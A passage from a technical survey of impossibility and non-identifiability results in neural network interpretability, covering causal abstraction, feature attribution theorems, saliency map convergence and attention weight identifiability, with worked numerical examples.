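# Obstruction results in interpretability: proofs and evidence that a level of description cannot capture what a neural network does

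## What does it mean for a description of a neural network to fail?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training tunes these parameters on data, so nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up following. Researchers can read every parameter and repeat every calculation exactly, and still not know why a language model refuses one request and answers another. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this a reversal of the usual order of science. Physicists observe a system and look for the mathematics behind it, while interpretability researchers start with the complete mathematics and need experiments to understand it.

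Interpretability researchers want a shorter account of a network that a person can follow. Any such account depends on a level of description, which is a choice of what counts as the network's parts and which claims about them are allowed. An obstruction result is a proof that no description at a given level can meet a stated standard for a stated class of networks, or that so many descriptions meet the standard that meeting it shows nothing.

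"Obstruction result" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers usually write of impossibility, vacuity or non-identifiability, and "obstruction" can have a narrower meaning. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026), for example, uses it for measurable barriers that prevent descriptions valid in separate contexts from being combined into one account of a layer. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Each theorem therefore comes with its own definition of a description, and readers need to check what that definition includes before deciding what the theorem rules out.

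### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces another. Each position in the output list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

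Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the work of one layer as two additions to the stream H:

H′ = H + Attn(H), and then H″ = H′ + MLP(H′).

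The attention step, Attn, moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own weights for how much information one token takes from another. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network of neurons that processes each token separately.

### Candidate levels

The most external level of description treats the network as a closed box and scores each input variable, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a prompt, for how much it contributes to the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects these scores with the question of why a model made one particular decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's internal parts to learn how it solves a whole class of problems.

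The most obvious internal parts of a neural network are its layers, attention heads and neurons, which the architecture defines. Researchers can find them without extra tools and change their values directly. However, these parts may not be meaningful ones. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span more than one layer.

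A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. One drawback of using directions, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), is that finding them requires an external tool, such as a trained classifier. Sparse features are directions from a large learned dictionary, only a few of which are active on any one input. They are meant to address superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out one task. The most abstract description is an algorithm, a list of variables and steps that doesn't mention neurons.

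An older scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr helps to place these. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from the right and carry, or it might work in binary. At the implementation level, it might be mechanical or made of silicon. We can know that the register adds without knowing its algorithm or its hardware, so the paper urges every study to state the level of its main claim. A good deal of confusion in interpretability comes from using evidence at one level to support a claim at another.

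### The equal-description test

Let f(x) be a network's behaviour on input x, and let d(x) be the description of what happens on that input. The description captures the behaviour if someone who knows only d(x) could work out f(x). This means there must be a rule g such that f(x) = g(d(x)) for every input x.

Such a rule exists exactly when inputs with the same description also have the same behaviour. If a rule g exists and two inputs a and b have the same description, then g returns the same value for both, so f(a) = f(b). Conversely, if inputs with the same description always have the same behaviour, we can define g by assigning each description the behaviour its inputs share. A single pair of inputs with the same description but different behaviour therefore rules out every g, however complex.

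A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to see the test at work. Let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),

and let the output be h1 − 2h2. Suppose that someone proposes to describe the hidden layer by its total activity, h1 + h2.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Sum h1 + h2 | Output h1 − 2h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The sum is 1 in both cases but the outputs differ, so a description that uses only the sum cannot determine the output. Approximation does not help much, because the best single guess for a sum of 1 is −0.5, which misses both outputs by 1.5. For the inputs (t, 0) and (0, t), the unavoidable error grows to 1.5t.

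If the hidden neurons stay the same but the output changes to h1 + h2, the sum determines the output completely. The hidden layer is identical in both networks, so a researcher who recorded only hidden activations could not tell the networks apart. Whether a description of some parts of a network is adequate depends on how the rest of the network uses those parts.

Whether the description fails also depends on the inputs. If x1 is never smaller than x2, then h2 is always zero, and the sum captures the original network's output.

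The test can rule out a level of description, but passing it does not show that the level explains anything. The complete list of activations passes without explaining anything. So does the input itself, since two inputs with the same description are then the same input.

The same reasoning applies to experiments on networks. If two mechanisms would yield the same data in an experiment but differ in some property, the experiment cannot establish which of them has that property. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a pair, consisting of a network of four noisy units with feedback between them and a chain in which signals travel one way. Their input–output statistics are identical at a fixed delay. Their integrated information, a measure of the cause–effect power that a system loses when it is cut into parts, is 0.28 bits for the network with feedback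 and zero for the chain. No number of input–output trials at that delay can certify that the first network's value is above zero, but recording a single internal unit brings the expected odds to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

### What interventions add

A description can give the right output on every input and still misrepresent how the network computes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations layer by layer. Researchers test the intermediate steps with interventions, in which they set some activations by hand and let the rest of the network run as usual.

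The equal-description test also applies to interventions. Two internal states with the same description should have the same effect when an experimenter imposes them. In the small network above, an experimenter can set the sum to 3 by setting (h1, h2) to (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 2). If the output is h1 + h2, all three give 3. If the output is h1 − 2h2, they give 3, −6 and −3, so "set the sum to 3" has no definite effect. Interventions test a description more strictly than inputs do, because they can impose states that no input produces. The state (1, 2) is an example, since at most one of the two neurons is positive on any input.

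Causal abstraction is the general form of this demand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. They then require two translations. The map τ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm, and the map ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. For every intervention I that ω covers, two routes must lead to the same place:

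- intervene on the network with I, let it run, and translate the resulting state with τ;
- translate the intervention into ω(I), apply it to the algorithm, and let the algorithm run.

A description of a neural network fails if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the description gives a different answer from translating first and then intervening. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) says that mapping and running the mechanism must give the same result in either order.

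In the most common version, each variable of the algorithm is assigned its own cluster of neurons. The clusters do not overlap, and some neurons may go unused. But many concepts do not align with individual neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) describes the usual extension, in which an invertible function called an alignment map first rewrites the activations in new coordinates. Each variable is then assigned a cluster of these coordinates instead of a cluster of neurons.

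In practice, researchers check the condition with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, replace part of the base run's internal state with the same part from the source run, and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

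An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much stricter this is than agreement on inputs. Their network has the neurons h1 and h2 from above and a third, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2). For positive inputs, half the sum of the three neurons is the larger of x1 and x2. They reduce this network to an algorithm that checks whether x1 is at least x2, then copies x1 if so and x2 otherwise. The algorithm is correct on every input, and they present it as an abstraction of the network.

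With the mechanisms as printed, an interchange intervention leads to a different conclusion. Suppose the base input is (5, 2) and the source input is (2, 5). On the base input, the neurons have values (3, 0, 7) and the output is 5. On the source input, h1 and h2 are 0 and 3. Substituting those two values into the base run gives (0, 3, 7), and the output is still 5. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm changes the answer "yes, x1 is larger" to "no", so the algorithm copies x2 and returns 2.

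The two routes give different results because the network never uses the result of the comparison. Its output depends on h1 and h2 only through their sum, which is the distance between x1 and x2 and equals 3 in both runs. An algorithm that computes this distance, adds the total of the inputs and halves the result passes the same check. The sum of h1 and h2 is the right level of description for this network, although it was inadequate for the first one.

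Real networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly. Geiger and colleagues also define a graded form, for which the investigator chooses a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. The faithfulness score depends on all three choices.

### The form of an obstruction and the four kinds of failure

An obstruction result depends on a class of models, a class of descriptions and a standard of success. For the small network with output h1 − 2h2, the class of models contains only that network, the descriptions are all functions of h1 + h2, and the standard is the exact output on every input. The result no longer holds if the output is changed to h1 + h2, if the description can use h1 and h2 separately, or if the inputs where x2 is larger are excluded. Published theorems are just as sensitive to their terms. In particular,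 it matters whether a theorem shows that the descriptions fail for every network in its class or only for at least one.

Descriptions can fail in four ways. One is information loss, where two cases with different behaviour receive the same description. The sum in the small network is an example. Geiger and colleagues give an even simpler one, in which a variable X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. A description that merges the two values of X doesn't determine whether Y is 2 or 3.

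A description also fails if it is vacuous, meaning that it can be made to fit any network, so we learn nothing about a particular network from the fit. Sutter and colleagues prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that unrestricted alignment maps can match any algorithm to any network.

Non-identifiability means that incompatible descriptions fit the same network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that small networks trained on XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) perfectly implemented both candidate algorithms tested, each in several places. The problem does not seem limited to small networks, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

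Intractability means that no feasible computation can find or check a good description, though one may exist. A set of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, as Mueller and colleagues note, and any of them might be the one that matters. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. He, Wu and colleagues tested every subset of only the 14 most influential heads, which was already 16,384 subsets. These large counts do not prove intractability on their own, because a theorem must also rule out methods that find the right subset without testing them all.

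Vacuity implies non-identifiability, because a method that fits every algorithm to a network also fits incompatible ones. The converse is false, because a standard may reject nearly every algorithm and still accept two incompatible ones. Fixing one failure can also cause another. Information loss calls for a richer class of descriptions, but a class that is rich enough becomes vacuous.

### Theorems and experiments

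A team may fail to find a description at some level because no adequate one exists there. The search may also have got stuck, the dictionary of features may have been too small, or the test inputs may have been badly chosen. A failed search is evidence against the candidates the team tried, whereas an impossibility theorem rules out every candidate in its class, including those nobody has thought of.

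When the class of descriptions is small, exhaustive search narrows the gap between failing to find one that works and showing that none exists. He, Wu and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They report that no single attention head or pair of heads among the model's 144 is enough to carry the answer. This result is firm for the model, task, prompts and success threshold they used, but it does not establish anything beyond them.

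One experiment can, however, refute a specific claim. Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active sparse features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For one set of features from GPT-2, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the features track meaning. Overlap could fall even lower for other substitutions, and ruling that out would require a proof covering all permitted inputs. The low overlap also doesn't by itself show that the features are at fault. The underlying model changed its predicted next token for 21% of these paraphrases, so some of the shift in features may reflect a real change in the model's processing.

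A theorem about all networks of some design can be a poor guide to trained networks, because it covers every setting of the parameters and training may never produce most of them. If it proves only that a level of description fails for some network, trained networks may be quite different from that one. A theorem that holds for every network also applies to trained networks that meet its assumptions, but it can miss what training changes. Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm to language models with random parameters, but they also found that the alignment map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on.

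Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise. A worst-case theorem about arbitrary networks cannot refute it, because the conjecture covers only algorithms that training produces. Training does not guarantee a unique mechanism. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

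## Do importance scores for inputs reveal how a model behaves?

Feature attribution, the most external level of description, scores a model's input variables. A bank might compute scores for an applicant's income, age and account balance, and a hospital might compute one for every pixel of an X-ray. People usually want these scores to predict what would happen if the input were slightly different, such as whether the bank would approve the loan if the applicant earned more, or whether the diagnosis would change without the watermark in the corner of the X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of the most widely used kinds of score can fail to answer such questions any better than a coin flip.

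### How the scores work

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input variable at the input x. It depends only on how the model behaves right at x, so a variable can matter a great deal and still score zero if the output has levelled off there. Integrated Gradients and SHAP address this by comparing x with a baseline, which may be a single reference input (often an all-black image) or a set of training examples.

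Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline input b to x and averages the slope along the way. The score of variable j is

Φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

SHAP scores each variable of an input x by how much fixing its value changes the model's average output. For a set S of variables, let v(S) be the average output when the variables in S keep their values from x and all the others take values from the baseline data. The score of variable j is a weighted average of the change v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all sets S that leave out j. With d variables, the weight of S is |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!. With two variables, each of the two changes gets a weight of one half.

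Both methods are complete, meaning their scores add up to the output at x minus the average output on the baseline. They are also linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Researchers often present these properties as reasons to trust the methods more than plain gradients.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

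With a single input variable and a single baseline input, completeness determines the score entirely, because the score has to equal f(x) − f(b). Consider three functions with baseline 0 and input 1:

f(x) = x, g(x) = x − 0.5 sin(2πx), and h(x) = max(x, 1 − x).

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
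| g | 0 | 1.19 | 1 | 0.81 | −2.14 | 1 |
| h | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 0 |

The slope of g is 1 − π cos(2πx), which is 1 − π, or about −2.14, at x = 1. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of g from 0 to 1, and the cosine term cancels out over this full cycle. The input therefore scores 1 for both f and g, although raising it slightly from 1 increases f and decreases g. This is information loss, but here whole models share a description, rather than inputs to one model.

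The function h is identical to f near 1, but its score is 0, so a zero score does not show that the output is insensitive to the variable. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an analysis of cancer trials that used near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP computes) as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

All three scores correctly measure how far the output at 1 is from the output at 0, but using them as a guide to what happens near 1 is a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces such failures to people using a method for a question it was not designed to answer, often without stating choices such as the baseline.

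### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of scores as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as feature j increases within a distance δ of its current value. The user sees only the scores and uses a rule to decide whether to reject the hypothesis that the output rises. The rule can take any form and may involve chance.

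Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping "rises" for the rising model on which the rule does worst. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it for the falling model on which the rule does worst. A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of one half, and a user who always answers "falls" has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. In both cases the sum is 1. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

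specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The theorem assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values of feature j outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. One training example with such a value is enough. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and attribution works correctly for them.

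The proof generalises the comparison of f and g:

1. Take a model that depends only on feature j. By linearity and completeness, the score of j is the model's output at x minus its average output on the baseline, and every other feature scores zero.
2. Change the model outside the neighbourhood. This changes the baseline average, and therefore the score, but it leaves the behaviour near x as it was. The score of j can be given any value in this way.
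3. Build one model that rises near x and one that falls, and adjust both until feature j has the same score in each.
4. Any rule now rejects "rises" with the same probability t for both models. Its specificity is at most 1 − t and its sensitivity at most t, so their sum is at most 1.

The two models have identical scores, so no rule based only on the scores can tell them apart. But specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so a rule that fails by this standard could still work for most trained networks.

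Bilodeau and colleagues respond partly with a result about averages. They consider the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and conclude that the score and the slope have different signs for between a quarter and a half of them. This holds if the baseline has mean zero and its average value of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. The printed proposition includes only the second condition, which is not enough. For example, with n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the functions.

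Their experiments on trained networks are more persuasive. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and computed scores for 20 test examples per dataset. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They used the scores for two tasks, predicting whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more and identifying the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs near x) are more local methods, and they did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to chance. The image results are less relevant to practical use, since each feature was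 a single pixel and people rarely need to know the effect of changing one pixel.

Correlated inputs create a separate problem for ranking features. When two variables carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once ("complete" here refers to the ranking, not to scores adding up). The core argument takes four lines, and a version of it has been formalised in the proof-checking language Lean.

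### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the task precisely and then run the model on the inputs that matter for it. Suppose a user wants to know whether an output stays at zero as one feature moves across an interval of length δ, or reaches at least ε somewhere. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, a function that reaches ε needs some distance to get back to zero. The user can therefore try n random points and look for a nonzero output. This test never raises a false alarm, and Bilodeau and colleagues give its sensitivity as

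1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a sensitivity of about 92%. The impossibility proof for SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds when there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

The drawback is that the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 evaluations to exceed 90%.

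A gradient takes much less computation, and they show that it can detect sensitivity to very small changes where complete and linear methods may fail. But how small the changes must be depends on the model. For any distance fixed in advance, some differentiable function is flat at x but climbs steeply within that distance, and its gradient at x is zero, just as it would be for a constant function.

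### What does an explanation rule out?

Whether a gradient is useful therefore depends on what the user already knows about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this point that covers several kinds of explanation without assuming what the user wants to find out.

The user starts with a class of functions that might be the model. Once the user learns the prediction at an input x₀, only the functions that give the same prediction there remain. Günther and colleagues call this set F_predict. The functions in F_predict that also fit the explanation form the set F_explain, which may be smaller or the same size. The question is whether F_explain is smaller in a way that matters.

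The number of functions a gradient excludes is a misleading measure of how much a user learns from it. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of comparisons, such as "is income above 40,000?", and gives one constant output for each resulting group. Its gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundaries between groups. A user who learns that the gradient is zero at x₀ can rule out trees with a boundary there, but still knows nothing useful about the tree.

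Günther and colleagues therefore measure each set by its Rademacher complexity, which is its ability to fit random labels. To compute it, one draws n inputs at random, labels each +1 or −1 by coin flip, and finds the function in the set that agrees best with the labels. The complexity is the average agreement over many repetitions. For functions with values between −1 and 1, it ranges from 0 for a set containing a single function, because a fixed function agrees with coin flips no better than chance, to 1 for a set that can produce any values at any inputs. An explanation is informative if F_explain has a strictly lower complexity than F_predict.

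In the one-variable example, the prediction and the score are both 1, so the user learns from the score only that the output at 0 is 0. If the model must be a straight line, the two known points determine the whole model. But a model that could be any differentiable function could still fit random labels everywhere else.

The same reasoning shows why gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. We can alter the function in F_predict that best fits a set of random labels so that its gradient at x₀ matches the explanation, changing the function only in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀. If the neighbourhood is small enough, it contains none of the labelled inputs, so the altered function fits the labels just as well.

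SHAP is a harder case because its scores depend on the model's outputs far from x₀, though only through the model's overall average and its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any labels inside tiny boxes that avoid all of these points, and then match the SHAP scores using the rest of the space. Even for sums of deep one-variable trees, where SHAP correctly recovers each variable's contribution at x₀, it remains uninformative about the model's behavior at other inputs.

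Günther and colleagues prove similar results for two other kinds of explanation, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that defines a region around x₀, together with the share of inputs in that region that receive the same decision as x₀. A counterfactual is an input that receives a different decision from x₀.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; linear functions with small, steep wiggles | Linear functions; functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate |
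| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth, and sums of such one-variable trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Even trees of unlimited depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Even trees of unlimited depth and all continuous functions |

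Günther and colleagues summarise their work as a proof that useful local explanations cannot exist for arbitrarily complex functions, but their own results include two exceptions. An anchor without exceptions, or a counterfactual known to be the nearest one, guarantees the same decision throughout a region around x₀, which is informative however complex the model is. But ordinary counterfactual software searches for some nearby input with a different decision and does not prove that this input is the nearest.

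An explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity by any amount, however small. Because complexity depends on the best-fitting functions in a class, a few irregular functions can make an explanation count as uninformative even if nearly all plausible models are smooth. A gradient, however, is informative for every finite limit on how quickly slopes change, including limits too loose to be useful in practice. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and leave how to measure the amount of information to future work.

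### Explanations that hold over a region

Simpler models can restore information, and so can a guarantee about how much a complex model's explanation changes nearby. Günther and colleagues call a gradient locally stable if, within a stated distance of x₀, it changes by at most δ per unit of distance. They prove that a gradient with this guarantee is informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes, although the gradient alone is not.

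The function g shows what the guarantee adds. Its slope at 1 is −2.14, and the slope never changes faster than 2π² (about 19.7) per unit. The output at 1 + t therefore differs from the straight-line estimate 1 − 2.14t by at most 9.87t². From these two numbers, we can conclude that increasing the input from 1 by any amount up to 0.2 lowers the output. Neither the score of 1 nor the slope alone would justify that conclusion.

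*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to loan decisions. In its example, a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account is told to reapply with $14,000. She will probably assume that more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still apply when she is two years older. For a complex model, either assumption may be false.

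Their remedy is an explanation card, on which the provider states when the advice holds. They made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 Deutschmarks. Larger savings also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but changes in job or number of dependants might.

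Amoukou and Brunel (2025) find in *Regional Explanations* that local Shapley values and LIME do not reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent inputs. They propose R-LOCO, another region-based method, which divides the input space into regions where features have similar importance. It then scores each input by applying a global attribution method within its region.

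A regional guarantee can be trusted only as far as the evidence supports it, and its provider may have reasons to overstate it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who can see a model's decisions and local explanations but not its internals. The auditors pool this information and check it for consistency, and the paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes.

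### Saliency maps that ignore the last layers

An explanation that doesn't depend on the model is uninformative for every class of functions. Some methods for producing saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision, come close to this. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that many of these maps barely depend on the network's last layers, even though those layers determine which class the network chooses.

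Backpropagation computes a gradient by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Modified backpropagation methods pass back a quantity called relevance in the same way, but use different rules. One common rule, the z⁺-rule, divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions, and ignores the negative ones. Under this rule, passing relevance back through a layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries.

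Suppose that each layer has two neurons and divides relevance according to the matrix

A = [0.7 0.3; 0.3 0.7],

where the semicolon separates the rows. To explain class 1, we start with relevance (1, 0), and to explain class 2, with (0, 1). After one layer, the results are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which are easy to tell apart. After five layers they are about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the two classes have almost the same explanation.

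Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular, the product of the matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. This is because the columns of the first matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication mixes them in non-negative proportions, which shrinks the cone towards a single direction. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, a rotation matrix keeps two perpendicular vectors perpendicular through any number of layers.

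Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem doesn't determine how much the maps of a particular network have converged. Sixt and colleagues measured this on 200 images per dataset, using a small network and two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On VGG-16, one z⁺-rule method gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image.

The proof covers only some of the methods that failed in these tests. It applies to the z⁺-rule, and therefore to Excitation Backprop, one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, whose other rules are also non-negative. The evidence that PatternAttribution converges is mainly empirical. Guided Backprop fails for a different reason. It sets negative values to zero at each step, so it is no longer a chain of matrix multiplications.

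DeepLIFT was the only modified method Sixt and colleagues tested that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted. They suggest negative relevance as a direction for better methods, but the versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation that gave it enough weight to avoid convergence also produced noisy maps.

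*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes keeping the maps but interpreting them as displays of the input information the network uses in its decision, not as scores for the inputs. This interpretation would help explain why these methods have detected spurious correlations despite failing the tests above. But if two classes have nearly the same map, the map cannot show which class the highlighted pixels support.

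## Can single neurons or attention weights be the parts of an explanation?

Attention weights and neurons are the most accessible parts of a language model because a researcher can read either as a number while the model runs, and each seems to have an obvious meaning. Attention weights are an unreliable measure of how much one word draws on another because many different sets of them produce the same result. Neurons are hard to interpret as detectors for particular features of the input because a network may represent more features than it has neurons.

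### Different weights, same output

To update a token, an attention head compares that token's query vector with the key vector of every token it can attend to. The softmax function converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. The rest of the network receives only this average.

Suppose an attention head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give an output of 1, and so do the weights (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). The middle token has the largest weight in the first case and almost none in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same output from the head in both.

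In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are not identifiable whenever the sequence is long enough. Let the sequence have n tokens and each value vector have d numbers.

1. Stack the value vectors as the rows of a matrix V. The head's output is aV, where a is the row of n weights.
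2. V has only d columns, so its rank is at most d. If n is larger than d, some rows are combinations of others, and there are non-zero vectors z for which zV = 0. These vectors form a space of at least n − d dimensions.
3. The weights a + z give the same output as a. To add up to 1 they need a z whose entries sum to zero. This extra condition leaves at least n − d − 1 dimensions.
4. No weight may be negative. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough multiple of z keeps them there.

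If a sequence has at least 2 more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many valid sets of weights therefore give the same output. In the example, n is 3, d is 1 and z is any multiple of (1, −2, 1). In BERT, an early transformer language model, value vectors have 64 numbers, so with a sequence of 512 tokens, the weights for each token in each head can vary in at least 447 dimensions without changing the output.

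Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and call the remainder effective attention. In the three-token example, it is (0, 0.2, 0.4) for every set of weights with output 1. These numbers don't add up to 1, and in other cases some of the numbers are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that is also unique but remains a probability distribution.

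Using effective attention instead of raw weights can change what a researcher concludes. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights have a large peak on a marker that separates pieces of text. This peak disappears in effective attention, which fits an earlier suggestion that attention to the marker does nothing. But all attention weights that produce the same output have the same effective attention, so it describes the output, not how the head computed it.

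A head computes exactly one set of weights for a given query and set of keys, so the theorem does not make attention weights arbitrary. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues analysed only how the head averages values, not how it computes the weights, and that low-dimensional key vectors can restrict which weights are possible. If the three tokens have keys 0, 1 and 2 and the query is a single number q, the weights are proportional to 1, e^q and e^(2q). Raising q always shifts weight towards the later tokens, so the output is 1 only when q is zero and the weights are equal. The output therefore determines the weights in this example, even though n exceeds d by 2.

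Attention weights also lose information, because they leave out the values they multiply. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give an output of 1 with the values 0, 1 and 2, but an output of 2 with the values 0, 1 and 6. A token whose value is 0 contributes nothing, whatever its weight. Some researchers therefore take the size of the transformed value vectors into account, one of several repairs that *Order in the Court* (2021) lists.

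*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a practical example from prompts that tell a language model not to produce a particular word. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the mention of the word received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The phrase "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so individual heads may still have differed.

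### The dispute of 2019

The ability to change attention weights without changing the output was central to a dispute about models older than today's transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, mostly classifiers of short texts such as film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

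Jain and Wallace had two kinds of evidence. Attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients and the effect of leaving the word out. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part convincing. Jain and Wallace also replaced the weights in trained models, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction nearly unchanged. They found such weights easily and concluded that the original weights could not faithfully explain the prediction.

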